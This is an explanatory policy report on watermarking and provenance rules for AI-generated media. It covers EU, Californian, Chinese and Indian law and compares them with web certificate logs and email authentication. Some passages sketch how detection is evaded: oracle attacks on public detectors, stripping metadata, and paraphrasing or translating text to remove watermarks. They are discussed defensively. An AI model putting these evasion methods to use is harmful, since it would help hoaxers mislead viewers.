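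About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 by 18 November, but only 103 of them had signed the section for providers, which includes a promise to provide a detector. Indicator had counted 82 signatories to that section in August. Some of the 103 may not make AI generators, since the section is also open to companies that only supply marking or detection tools.

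Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed that section. Seven of the thirteen companies in Indicator's census of detectors have not signed it: Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok and xAI. Indicator also found seven companies without a public detector, but they may not be the same seven. Companies can legally decline to sign, but authorities then have to assess each one's methods separately.

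### What the code leaves open about testing

Signatories must test their marks and detectors under realistic conditions before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. They must measure error rates on content of different lengths, sizes and subjects, and test whether marks survive deliberate attacks and ordinary changes such as cropping, compression, screenshots, and printing and scanning.

But the code calls for "low error rates" without giving a number, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of unmarked files and one that wrongly flags 2 per cent might both comply. It also doesn't specify how much of a picture testers should crop, so it can't be used to decide whether Meta's detector failed when it missed more than half of the pictures that Reuters had cropped.

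Until the field agrees on benchmarks, signatories also choose their own tests, using "internal benchmarks and industry best practices". Bringing in independent experts is optional. Signatories must report the results, but the code doesn't require them to publish anything. The closest the code comes to an audit is that an authority can request documents and access to the detector if it gives reasons, and could then run its own tests.

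A code can reasonably leave out a pass mark for detectors, because watermarking is changing quickly, there is no accepted benchmark for it, and a badly chosen pass mark set in 2026 might protect bad detectors for years. These reasons don't justify leaving out a requirement to publish test results. A company that has already measured its false-positive rate could publish it with a description of the test, so that a teacher or editor would know how much weight to give a result.

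The code sets a firmer deadline for making detectors work together. By 2 February 2027, signatories must do at least one of the following: offer a standard way for other software to query their detectors, put a public pointer to the right detector in each file, join a shared detection service, or adopt an equivalent solution of their own. Any of these could spare an editor from uploading the flood picture to several websites, but if companies choose different solutions, somebody will still have to connect them.

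### Image generators before the duty applied

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig provide a baseline for judging whether the law changes anything. They chose 50 widely used image generators from search results, app stores and Hugging Face, and made at least two images with each. One prompt was harmless ("A PhD student") and the other asked for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They checked the files and the companies' documentation for marks.

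The team found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38 per cent), though five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures. Metadata was the most common mark, and eight systems used an invisible watermark. The true share could be somewhat higher than 38 per cent, because the team could search only for watermarks with an available detector.

Marking depended heavily on who had built the underlying model. Eight of the ten companies that used their own model in their own product marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Many of those 40 ran on models from companies such as Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which include watermarking in some of their models, but the watermark often didn't appear in the finished pictures.

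Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems added one to the deepfake, but five of those let the user avoid it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. Only four (8 per cent) always applied one.

No repeat of this study has appeared since the duty took full effect three days ago. In the September 2026 upload audit that Rijsbosch also led, 11 of 17 test files had a working Content Credential. That result can't be compared directly with the 38 per cent, because the audit used ten AI tools, and the best-known companies were already marking their pictures in 2025. A useful repeat would test the small apps again. Only three of the 40 providers outside the Hugging Face group were based in the EU, so the results would also help show whether European authorities can enforce the duty abroad.

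### California's AI Transparency Act

California's law covers more of the steps between marking content and showing that mark to a reader, but its requirements take effect in stages. The legislature passed it as SB 942 in 2024 and amended it through AB 853 in 2025.

The first stage of California's rules began on 2 August 2026 and applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these providers must embed a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and audio that identifies the system, its version and the date. That is more than the EU's code requires. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detector that accepts uploads, web addresses and automated queries. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the hidden disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence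 within 96 hours.

The next requirements take effect on 1 January 2027 under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), and apply to social media, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must detect provenance data in the content they distribute, tell users clearly what it shows, and let them inspect it. They may not knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible. Platforms would then check provenance by default, and the loss of credentials that the Washington Post found on all eight platforms could become illegal.

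The duty has two important gaps. First, it covers only data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. A C2PA manifest should qualify, but a proprietary watermark such as SynthID probably doesn't, so a platform could ignore the signal most likely to survive an upload. Second, the law requires platforms to report whether a digital signature is available but doesn't explicitly require them to validate it. A platform might therefore tell users that a picture has a signature even though its certificate has been revoked. However, the law refers to data that "reliably indicates" a file's origin, and a court could decide that an unchecked signature isn't reliable.

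Also from January 2027, sites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly host one that lacks the hidden disclosure. This partly addresses WITNESS's complaint about open-weight models, because most people get them from such sites. The word "knowingly" may weaken the rule, since the law doesn't require hosts to test what developers upload.

Cameras, phones and recorders first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must embed the maker's name, the device and the time in what they record, by default and as far as technically feasible. Authentic photographs would then increasingly carry a provenance signal.

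#### Penalties and amendments

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation for providers, platforms and device makers. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for the penalty. A provider that had offered no detector from 2 August to 5 December would owe about $630,000 if each day counted once, which is a small sum for a large AI company. The total would be far higher if a court counted every unmarked picture separately, and it is unclear from the text which reading is right.

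Two bills would change the law again. SB 1000 would extend it to AI providers of every size, let them send users to a third party's detector, and drop the visible label. AB 2713 would change platforms' duties. Both bills were pending on 3 August, so this section describes the duties in the 2025 text.

In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), Josh Becker, the senator behind both SB 942 and SB 1000, gives two reasons for the changes. First, providers can currently choose a mark that platforms don't have to read, which SB 1000 would fix by requiring formats that work with common standards. Second, visible labels imply that everything unlabelled is authentic. The second reason is weaker because the German experiment on Instagram users found that labels lowered belief in labelled pictures about five times as much as they raised it in unlabelled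 ones. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, opposed dropping the visible label, arguing that it is the easiest way for a consumer to learn where a picture came from.

### China and India

China has required platforms to check uploads since 1 September 2025. Its labelling measures require AI services to record in a file's metadata that the content is synthetic and which service made it. Many services must also add a label that people can see or hear. A user may ask for a copy without this label, but the service must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a record for at least six months.

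When the fake flood arrives at a Chinese platform, the software has to look in the metadata first. What it finds determines the label:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the picture as synthetic | AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares it | Possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible AI label or other traces of AI | Suspected AI-generated |

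This design is better than a single label because it shows viewers how strong the evidence is. The middle category is a little odd, since few people would falsely say they had used AI. The last category matters most against hoaxes, because a picture falls into it when someone strips the metadata and says nothing about using AI. Whether the picture is labelled then depends on how good the platform's detection software is. If the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of real photographs, the platform would label 10,000 of every million real photographs "suspected".

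India's rules have applied since 20 February 2026. Services that create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with an identifier. Large social platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label content they confirm is synthetic. Verification is the most important of these duties because uploaders can lie. But files stripped of their labels and metadata are still hard to recognise, so Indian platforms face the same problem as Chinese ones.

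India enforces the duty mainly by threatening to remove a platform's immunity from liability for what its users post. Losing that immunity could cost a company far more than a fixed fine. The threat also gives platforms a reason to label anything doubtful, because wrongly labelling a photographer's picture is less risky for them than losing the immunity.

### Enforcement so far

California had apparent violations to pursue from the start. Gonzalez reported in Compliance Week that Indicator had found seven large companies that seemed to lack the required detector. Gonzalez named the officials who could act but mentioned no lawsuit. A missing detector is about the easiest breach to prove, since an official only has to check the company's website and ask the company where the tool is. If California doesn't act on those cases, companies will have little reason to fear a penalty for marks that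 don't survive cropping, a breach that is much harder to prove.

In the EU, the duty to mark has applied to older systems for only three days, so fines for breaking it would be surprising this soon. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool for the systems it supervises and a separate one for whistleblowers. The Commission acknowledges that enforcement also depends on member states appointing national authorities and giving them enough resources.

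In April 2025, before China's measures took effect, the country's internet regulator announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, with missing labels among its targets. Such campaigns can frighten platforms into acting, but they don't show what share of AI uploads a platform labels. To measure that, somebody would have to upload test files, as Indicator did elsewhere. In India, the clearest evidence of enforcement would be a court ruling that a platform had lost its immunity over an unlabelled fake.

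### Objections to the laws

Even supporters of these laws admit that the technology isn't ready. Becker acknowledges that some marks can't survive file compression or a deliberate attack. OpenAI backs the EU's code, but in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) it calls provenance "a nascent field" and asks regulators to be flexible. The California committee describes a trick in which someone feeds a real photograph into an AI tool that returns it unchanged except for a watermark. A real picture of a flood, for example, would then test as AI-generated.

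One defense of these laws is that a legal duty creates demand for better marks, and that platforms can treat a watermark as one piece of evidence. This is a better argument than the usual one, that the laws demand only what is technically feasible. That limit is fair to companies, but it doesn't help a photographer whose real picture now has an AI label.

Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. The EU's code lets them keep simpler records, use other companies' detectors and, if they have fewer than a million monthly users, charge for unusually heavy use. California exempts providers below that size altogether. The 2025 baseline suggests that a broad exemption would miss many unmarked pictures, because marking was rarest among apps built on other companies' models. It would be cheaper if the few companies that make those models built in a watermark that the apps inherit. The industry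 group TechNet also objects that SB 1000 could make providers that sell to businesses liable for content they neither see nor control. It wants an exemption for business use, but that could also exempt an advertising agency's deepfakes.

Privacy objections concern both the marks and the detectors. Disability Rights California points out that some people with conditions such as ALS speak through AI voice tools. A mark could present their own words as synthetic and reveal that they are disabled. Becker rejected a full exemption, which hoaxers might exploit, and amended SB 1000 so that the hidden disclosure states whether the tool is mainly assistive technology. This corrects the impression that the words are synthetic, but the file would now indicate the disability more directly. California's law and the EU's code both restrict what companies may retain from the files people submit to detectors.

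In the United States, a company could also argue that a compulsory label is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts have blocked two of California's laws on election deepfakes. Those laws made platforms remove or label certain political content and banned people from distributing some of it. The Transparency Act instead requires companies to attach facts about how a file was made, and courts have generally been more tolerant of rules that require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce. The argument would be stronger against a rule that forced a satirist to put a large warning across a cartoon, but California lets the user decide whether to add a visible label. According to Bloomberg Law, any challenge could come from the Trump administration, which opposes most state regulation of AI.

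## Systems in which software checks by default, and what AI signals would need

Browsers check the certificate of every encrypted website, and large email services check who sent each message. Websites and email senders adopted new safeguards quickly once software began rejecting those without them. Google started much of this as company policy, without a law requiring it.

### Web certificates and public logs

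When somebody visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate that links the site's key to its web address. The browser traces the certificate to an authority on its trust list and checks that the certificate hasn't expired. If either check fails, the browser shows a warning instead of the page. If only a picture or script on the page has a bad certificate, the browser usually leaves that item out.

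These checks can't detect a certificate that a trusted authority should never have issued, and most authorities can issue one for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Attackers used one of these, which covered Google's domains, to target people in Iran.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, was a response to that attack. An authority sends each certificate to several logs. Anyone can read these logs, and their operators can add entries but not remove them. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and the browser looks for these promises when it connects. A bank can then search the logs for certificates it never requested. Chrome required promises from at least two logs, one run by Google and one by another operator, so an attacker would need several operators to break their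 promises (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019, *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*).

Chrome introduced the requirement in stages. The dates for Symantec come from Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, the browser's own documentation.

| From | Certificates that needed logging | What Chrome did without it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Extended validation certificates | Stopped showing the company's name |
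| June 2016 | New ones from Symantec | Rejected them |
| September 2017 | Those of sites that asked for the rule | Rejected them |
| July 2018 | All those issued after 30 April 2018 | Rejected them |

By 2018 more than 60 per cent of encrypted web traffic supported certificate logging, and the new rules had caused few warnings. The researchers' explanation is that a small number of certificate authorities made most of the changes, so millions of site owners didn't have to do anything. This is convincing, even though six of the eight researchers worked at Google and used its data. Safari now rejects unlogged certificates too.

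Keeping errors rare mattered because people who saw a logging error often clicked past it or switched browsers. Browsers already had a problem with false alarms. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark and colleagues estimated that hundreds of millions of certificate warnings a month had innocent causes.

A public log also needs somebody to read it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up websites. Fina described them as internal tests. It revoked five within about half an hour, but the other seven stayed valid for nine days to more than three months.

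Cloudflare runs a certificate log and a monitoring service, but outsiders spotted the unauthorized certificates first. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that its system didn't send alerts for IP addresses, that it filtered alerts poorly, and that it had left out some of its domains because there were too many alerts. Cloudflare also mishandled the first two reports. It found no evidence of an attack. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices didn't by default trust Fina, which issued the certificates, but Microsoft did.

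Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* reports that the company has since extended its monitoring to more than 650,000 customer domains. But routine renewals produced so many alerts that a suspicious certificate was easy to miss.

### Email authentication

Email was originally much easier to fake than a website, because a sender could write any address in the "From" line. Three measures now make this harder:

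- **SPF** is a public list of the servers allowed to send a domain's mail.
- **DKIM** is a digital signature that the sending server adds to each message. The domain publishes the key for checking it.
- **DMARC** checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner ask other services to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

DMARC is necessary because a fraudster can pass SPF with their own domain while writing a bank's address in the "From" line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current specification, also lets domain owners request reports about the use of their names. The specification entered the internet's formal standards process only in May 2026, long after large email services had started using DMARC.

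After Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75 per cent, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In February 2024 Gmail introduced stricter rules for anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal accounts. These senders need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and must keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed in 2025.

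Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures showing that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 per cent, or 265 billion, in 2024. If both figures cover the same messages, about 140 billion unauthenticated ones still arrived. Valimail sells email authentication, but Google produced the figures.

Less unauthenticated mail doesn't necessarily mean less fraud, because a scammer can register a domain and set up all three measures. Gmail users did report 35 per cent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, attributes this to several new security features, including AI models that look for scams, so it isn't clear how much the sender rules contributed.

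Gmail has been enforcing the rules more strictly since November 2025. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that Gmail may delay or reject messages without SPF and DKIM, or send them to spam. The sender gets a code that identifies the fault and can check a compliance dashboard, so an honest company can find and fix its mistake.

Many domain owners have done only what the rules require. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid DMARC records on 52.1 per cent of the top 1.8 million domains, up from 29.1 per cent in 2023, but only 22.9 per cent asked other services to quarantine or reject failed messages. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* used a different list of domains and counted 458,467 DMARC records in July 2026. Only 46.9 per cent of these fully enforced a policy, down slightly from a month earlier. The most common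 record, on 58,064 domains, asked other services to take no action.

Berezin argues that the 2024 rules encouraged empty compliance by requiring only a DMARC record. He is right, but a record that specifies no action for failed messages can still be useful, because Gmail counts a failed DMARC test against a message anyway.

In 2017, the US government had ordered its own agencies to adopt DMARC and ask other services to reject messages that failed its checks. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption rose from about 14 per cent to more than 91 per cent in 18 months. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Google can't give orders to millions of private senders as a government can to its own agencies. Still, the government required the setting that offers protection, while Gmail accepted a record that might offer very little.

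### What the two systems have in common

Both systems have a checker that handles a large share of the traffic, an automatic test that uses few resources, a penalty for senders who fail it, and a way to correct mistakes. Social platforms already meet the first condition but do less well on the other three.

| Condition | Web certificates | Bulk email | Pictures on social platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
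| A checker that sees most traffic | Chrome, with over 2 billion installs by 2018 | Gmail, with over 2.5 billion users | The platform sees every upload |
| A cheap automatic test | Trust list, expiry date and log promises | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Cheap for signatures, but watermarks need access to a detector |
| A cost for failing | The page doesn't load | Delay, the spam folder or rejection | Usually none |
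| A way to correct errors | Get a new certificate | Error codes and a dashboard | Appeals on some platforms |

Being able to set rules for everyone also has risks. Google and Microsoft receive mail for 38.6 per cent of the popular domains Berezin measured, so a mistake in either company's filter can affect a large part of the world's email. A photographer would have a similar problem if a large platform wrongly rejected their pictures.

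### Where the comparison fails

A platform can't reject unsigned photographs the way Chrome rejects unlogged certificates. Hardly any photographs have a signed manifest, so blocking the rest would remove almost every picture from the platform, and nearly all of those pictures are presumably legitimate.

Email services can interpret a missing signature because each message claims to come from a particular domain, and the domain's owner can publish a rule about unsigned mail. An owner can also forbid all mail in the domain's name, and *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found more than 200,000 domains without mail servers whose SPF records did this. A news agency could similarly announce that it signs all its pictures. A platform would then have reason to distrust an unsigned picture carrying the agency's name, but the announcement would not help it judge an unsigned picture from an unknown account.

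Pictures also pass through more intermediaries. A website presents its own certificate every time somebody connects, while a photograph may go through an editing program, a messaging app and two social platforms before it reaches a viewer. Email has a milder version of this problem, since forwarding can break authentication. Gmail therefore exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the rule that the "From" domain must match. A similar exemption for pictures that have passed through intermediaries would cover most of the pictures people share.

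Errors are also harder to correct. A website owner can replace a faulty certificate and a company can resend an email, but a photographer can't take a signed picture of yesterday's flood.

Finally, a certificate shows that the browser has reached a particular web address, not that the shop there is honest. Similarly, a signed photograph can be genuine and still have a false caption. But the browser's check matters to every visitor because it confirms that they have reached the site they asked for. Someone looking at a picture of a flood mainly wants to know whether the flood happened, which a signature can only partly establish.

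Chrome's first stage is a better model for photographs than its last. In 2015 it still accepted extended validation certificates that lacked log promises, but stopped displaying the company name for them. A platform could similarly give a "camera original" badge only to pictures that pass every check, and treat the rest as it does now. That would give camera makers a modest reason to sign properly.

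### Validating manifests at upload

The most direct proposal is for platforms to validate each manifest when a file arrives, display the result and keep the record. Young and colleagues add that platforms should explore adding a manifest when they edit or convert a file, and that users should be able to download the complete manifest. A viewer could then open the full history in a separate tool, even if the feed had room for only a small label.

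Platforms would have to build this and bear most of the cost. Checking a signature takes very little computing, but preserving a useful record means signing a new manifest for every converted copy. Validating files at upload would fix failures like TikTok's two missed OpenAI files, and the preserved record would let the next platform check the picture again. California will require parts of this from 2027.

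It would do nothing about files that arrive without a manifest, including most hoaxes. More seriously, it could harm witnesses. Suppose someone uses an old phone to film police beating a prisoner, then removes the metadata to avoid arrest. The video is authentic but has no credentials. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of authentic media without credentials as credentials become common, and give recordings of human rights abuses as an example.

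A newer phone wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The witness might have no internet connection, and a certificate unique to the phone could link the video to other pictures they had taken. Young and colleagues call for secure on-device signing that works offline and is widely available, but this requires cameras with protected hardware, and the people who most need to prove that their footage is real may be the last to get them.

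Platforms can avoid much of this harm by never reducing a post's reach merely because it has no credential. They should also let people remove identifying details before posting, even though the post will then lose its badge. These steps won't stop governments from dismissing unsigned videos as fake, which they can already do.

### Microsoft's pairing of manifests and watermarks

A watermark can help recover a manifest that a file has lost. Under Microsoft's proposal, an AI company signs a manifest, stores a copy in a database, and embeds an identification number in the picture as a watermark. If someone strips the manifest, a checker reads the number and retrieves the stored copy.

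Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude if a picture had a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, which is a code computed from a picture's appearance that stays the same after small edits. They found 60 possible combinations of results, of which 20 gave high confidence. All 20 involved one of two routes:

1. The manifest is still attached, its signature is valid and its hash matches the file.
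2. The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

Some combinations are much more common than others, so the count of 20 doesn't mean that the method would work for a third of pictures. Young and colleagues acknowledge that most files will have no usable signal until C2PA is more widespread.

Both routes require a matching hash, which limits the proposal because platforms normally re-encode uploads, and re-encoding changes the file. The watermark in a downloaded copy might survive and lead to the right manifest, but the hash would no longer match. A mismatch could also mean that somebody had edited the picture, so the result would have low confidence.

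The pairing would therefore help most at upload, before the platform converts the file. If saving a video on a laptop had removed only its metadata, the platform could recover the manifest, validate it and sign a new one for the converted copy.

AI companies would have to embed the watermarks and pay to run the databases for as long as people might check the pictures. Nobody has settled whether there should be one central database or many connected ones. Platforms would pay for database queries and need access to each company's watermark detector.

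Privacy is the strongest objection if camera makers adopt the same method. A witness can remove an ordinary manifest from a photograph, but a watermark that survives editing could lead an investigator to the stored record, including the time, the device and perhaps the place. This persistence is useful for AI pictures, but a photograph's record should leave out anything that identifies the photographer, who should also be able to switch the watermark off.

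The method also can't work on unmarked pictures from open models. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

### Shared detectors

A platform can't check watermarks by default if it has to use a different tool for every AI company. A shared service could pass a file to each company's detector and return the results together, without any company giving up its key. Each AI company would have to build and maintain its own detector, while an industry body could run the service. The AI companies could pay for it, since their products create the need for checks, and platforms that submit millions of files could be charged fees.

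A shared service would also make it easier for attackers to test their edits against every detector at once. Young and colleagues call such probing an oracle attack and recommend safeguards such as multiple watermarks or unique keys before a company opens its detector to the public.

Multiple watermarks could work well here. The public detector might look for one while the company kept another for investigators. An attacker could use the public detector to confirm that the first watermark was gone, but could not test for the other. But each extra watermark would need its own false-positive limit, and heavy editing might remove both.

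Young and colleagues suggest giving trusted partners limited access to detectors that look for general traces of AI instead of a watermark. They also suggest withholding confidence scores, because an attacker could use them to check whether each change to the content helps it evade detection. A shared watermark service for platforms could follow the same approach. Small newsrooms and independent researchers might then struggle to get access, so someone other than the AI companies should decide who qualifies.

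### Mandatory revocation checks

Requiring validators to check for revoked certificates is the cheapest of these proposals and the easiest to justify. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to require this check, done in a way that protects privacy, and to have independent auditors test certified products. C2PA would change its specification, certificate issuers would publish their revocations, and developers would update their validators. They would also bear the costs, which should be small because C2PA's software already includes code for the check.

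The change would have stopped validators from accepting the Nikon pictures once Nikon revoked its certificates. A public log of C2PA certificates wouldn't have helped, because Nikon had correctly issued the certificates to its own customers and the fault was in the camera.

C2PA's main objection, the loss of privacy when a validator queries an issuer, doesn't apply to lists of revoked certificates. A list can also work quickly, as the 1.1.1.1 case shows. Within about nine hours of Cloudflare reporting the certificates, Microsoft had begun blocking them through a list it sends to users' computers. Fina finished revoking them about nine hours after that.

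It is harder to decide what a validator should do when it can't get up-to-date revocation information. If it rejects the picture, a server failure could make thousands of honest photographs look suspicious. If it accepts the picture, an attacker can exploit that by blocking the connection. The best option is probably to return a separate result, such as "signature valid, revocation not checked", and require applications to display it. Journalists could use that result, but many ordinary readers would ignore it.

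Revocation also harms honest users when a company has to cancel every certificate at once, as Nikon did. A trustworthy timestamp could let a validator keep accepting pictures signed before a key was stolen, but it couldn't separate real pictures from fake ones if the camera had been faulty from the start.

### Five requirements for text watermarks

Text needs different changes, because outsiders can't yet measure how well the deployed watermarks work. Nemecek and colleagues set out five requirements. AI companies could meet the first two on their own, but the other three need cooperation or new institutions.

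| Requirement | Who would supply it | What it would fix |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers with the watermark on and off, and a detector that returns scores | Each AI company | Outsiders could measure effects on quality and the detector's errors |
| Disclosure of the watermark's settings | Each AI company | People would know whether predictable text, such as code, goes unmarked |
| Accredited audits | An independent body with access to the company's systems | Someone could check whether keys identify customers, and people could dispute results |
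| A shared test protocol | A standards body or the European Commission | Results from different companies would be comparable |
| A common detection interface | AI companies together, perhaps through the EU's code | A checker could test text that several models had worked on |

The first two would take little work. A company can produce matching answers by changing one setting, and detectors already calculate a score before turning it into a verdict. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the settings wouldn't make watermarks easier to remove, because the successful attacks don't use them. That argument is convincing, but publishing the scores is riskier, for the reason Young and colleagues give. Companies should provide the scores only to auditors and approved researchers.

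Audits would cost more, and Nemecek and colleagues don't specify who should pay. AI companies could fund them, but an auditor chosen by the company it audits would have the same conflict of interest as TRUSTe. A regulator could instead charge the companies a fee and assign the auditors. Neither the Commission nor NIST has yet produced a test protocol detailed enough to use, but the Commission could supply one through the common rules that Article 50 lets it impose if the voluntary code proves inadequate.

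Even if companies met all five requirements, a determined writer could remove the watermark by translating the text or having another model paraphrase it. Better detectors would mostly catch people who made no effort to hide their use of AI. They might also catch some groups more often than others. In tests across 11 languages, watermarks were easier to detect in some languages than in others.

This makes automatic penalties much harder to justify for text than for bulk email. A company whose newsletter fails DKIM gets an error code and can correct the fault the same day, but a student whose essay triggers a detector may have used Claude only to fix the grammar and has nothing to correct. Companies should therefore publish reliable error rates and let people dispute results before a common interface makes it easy for every school and employer to test everything they receive.
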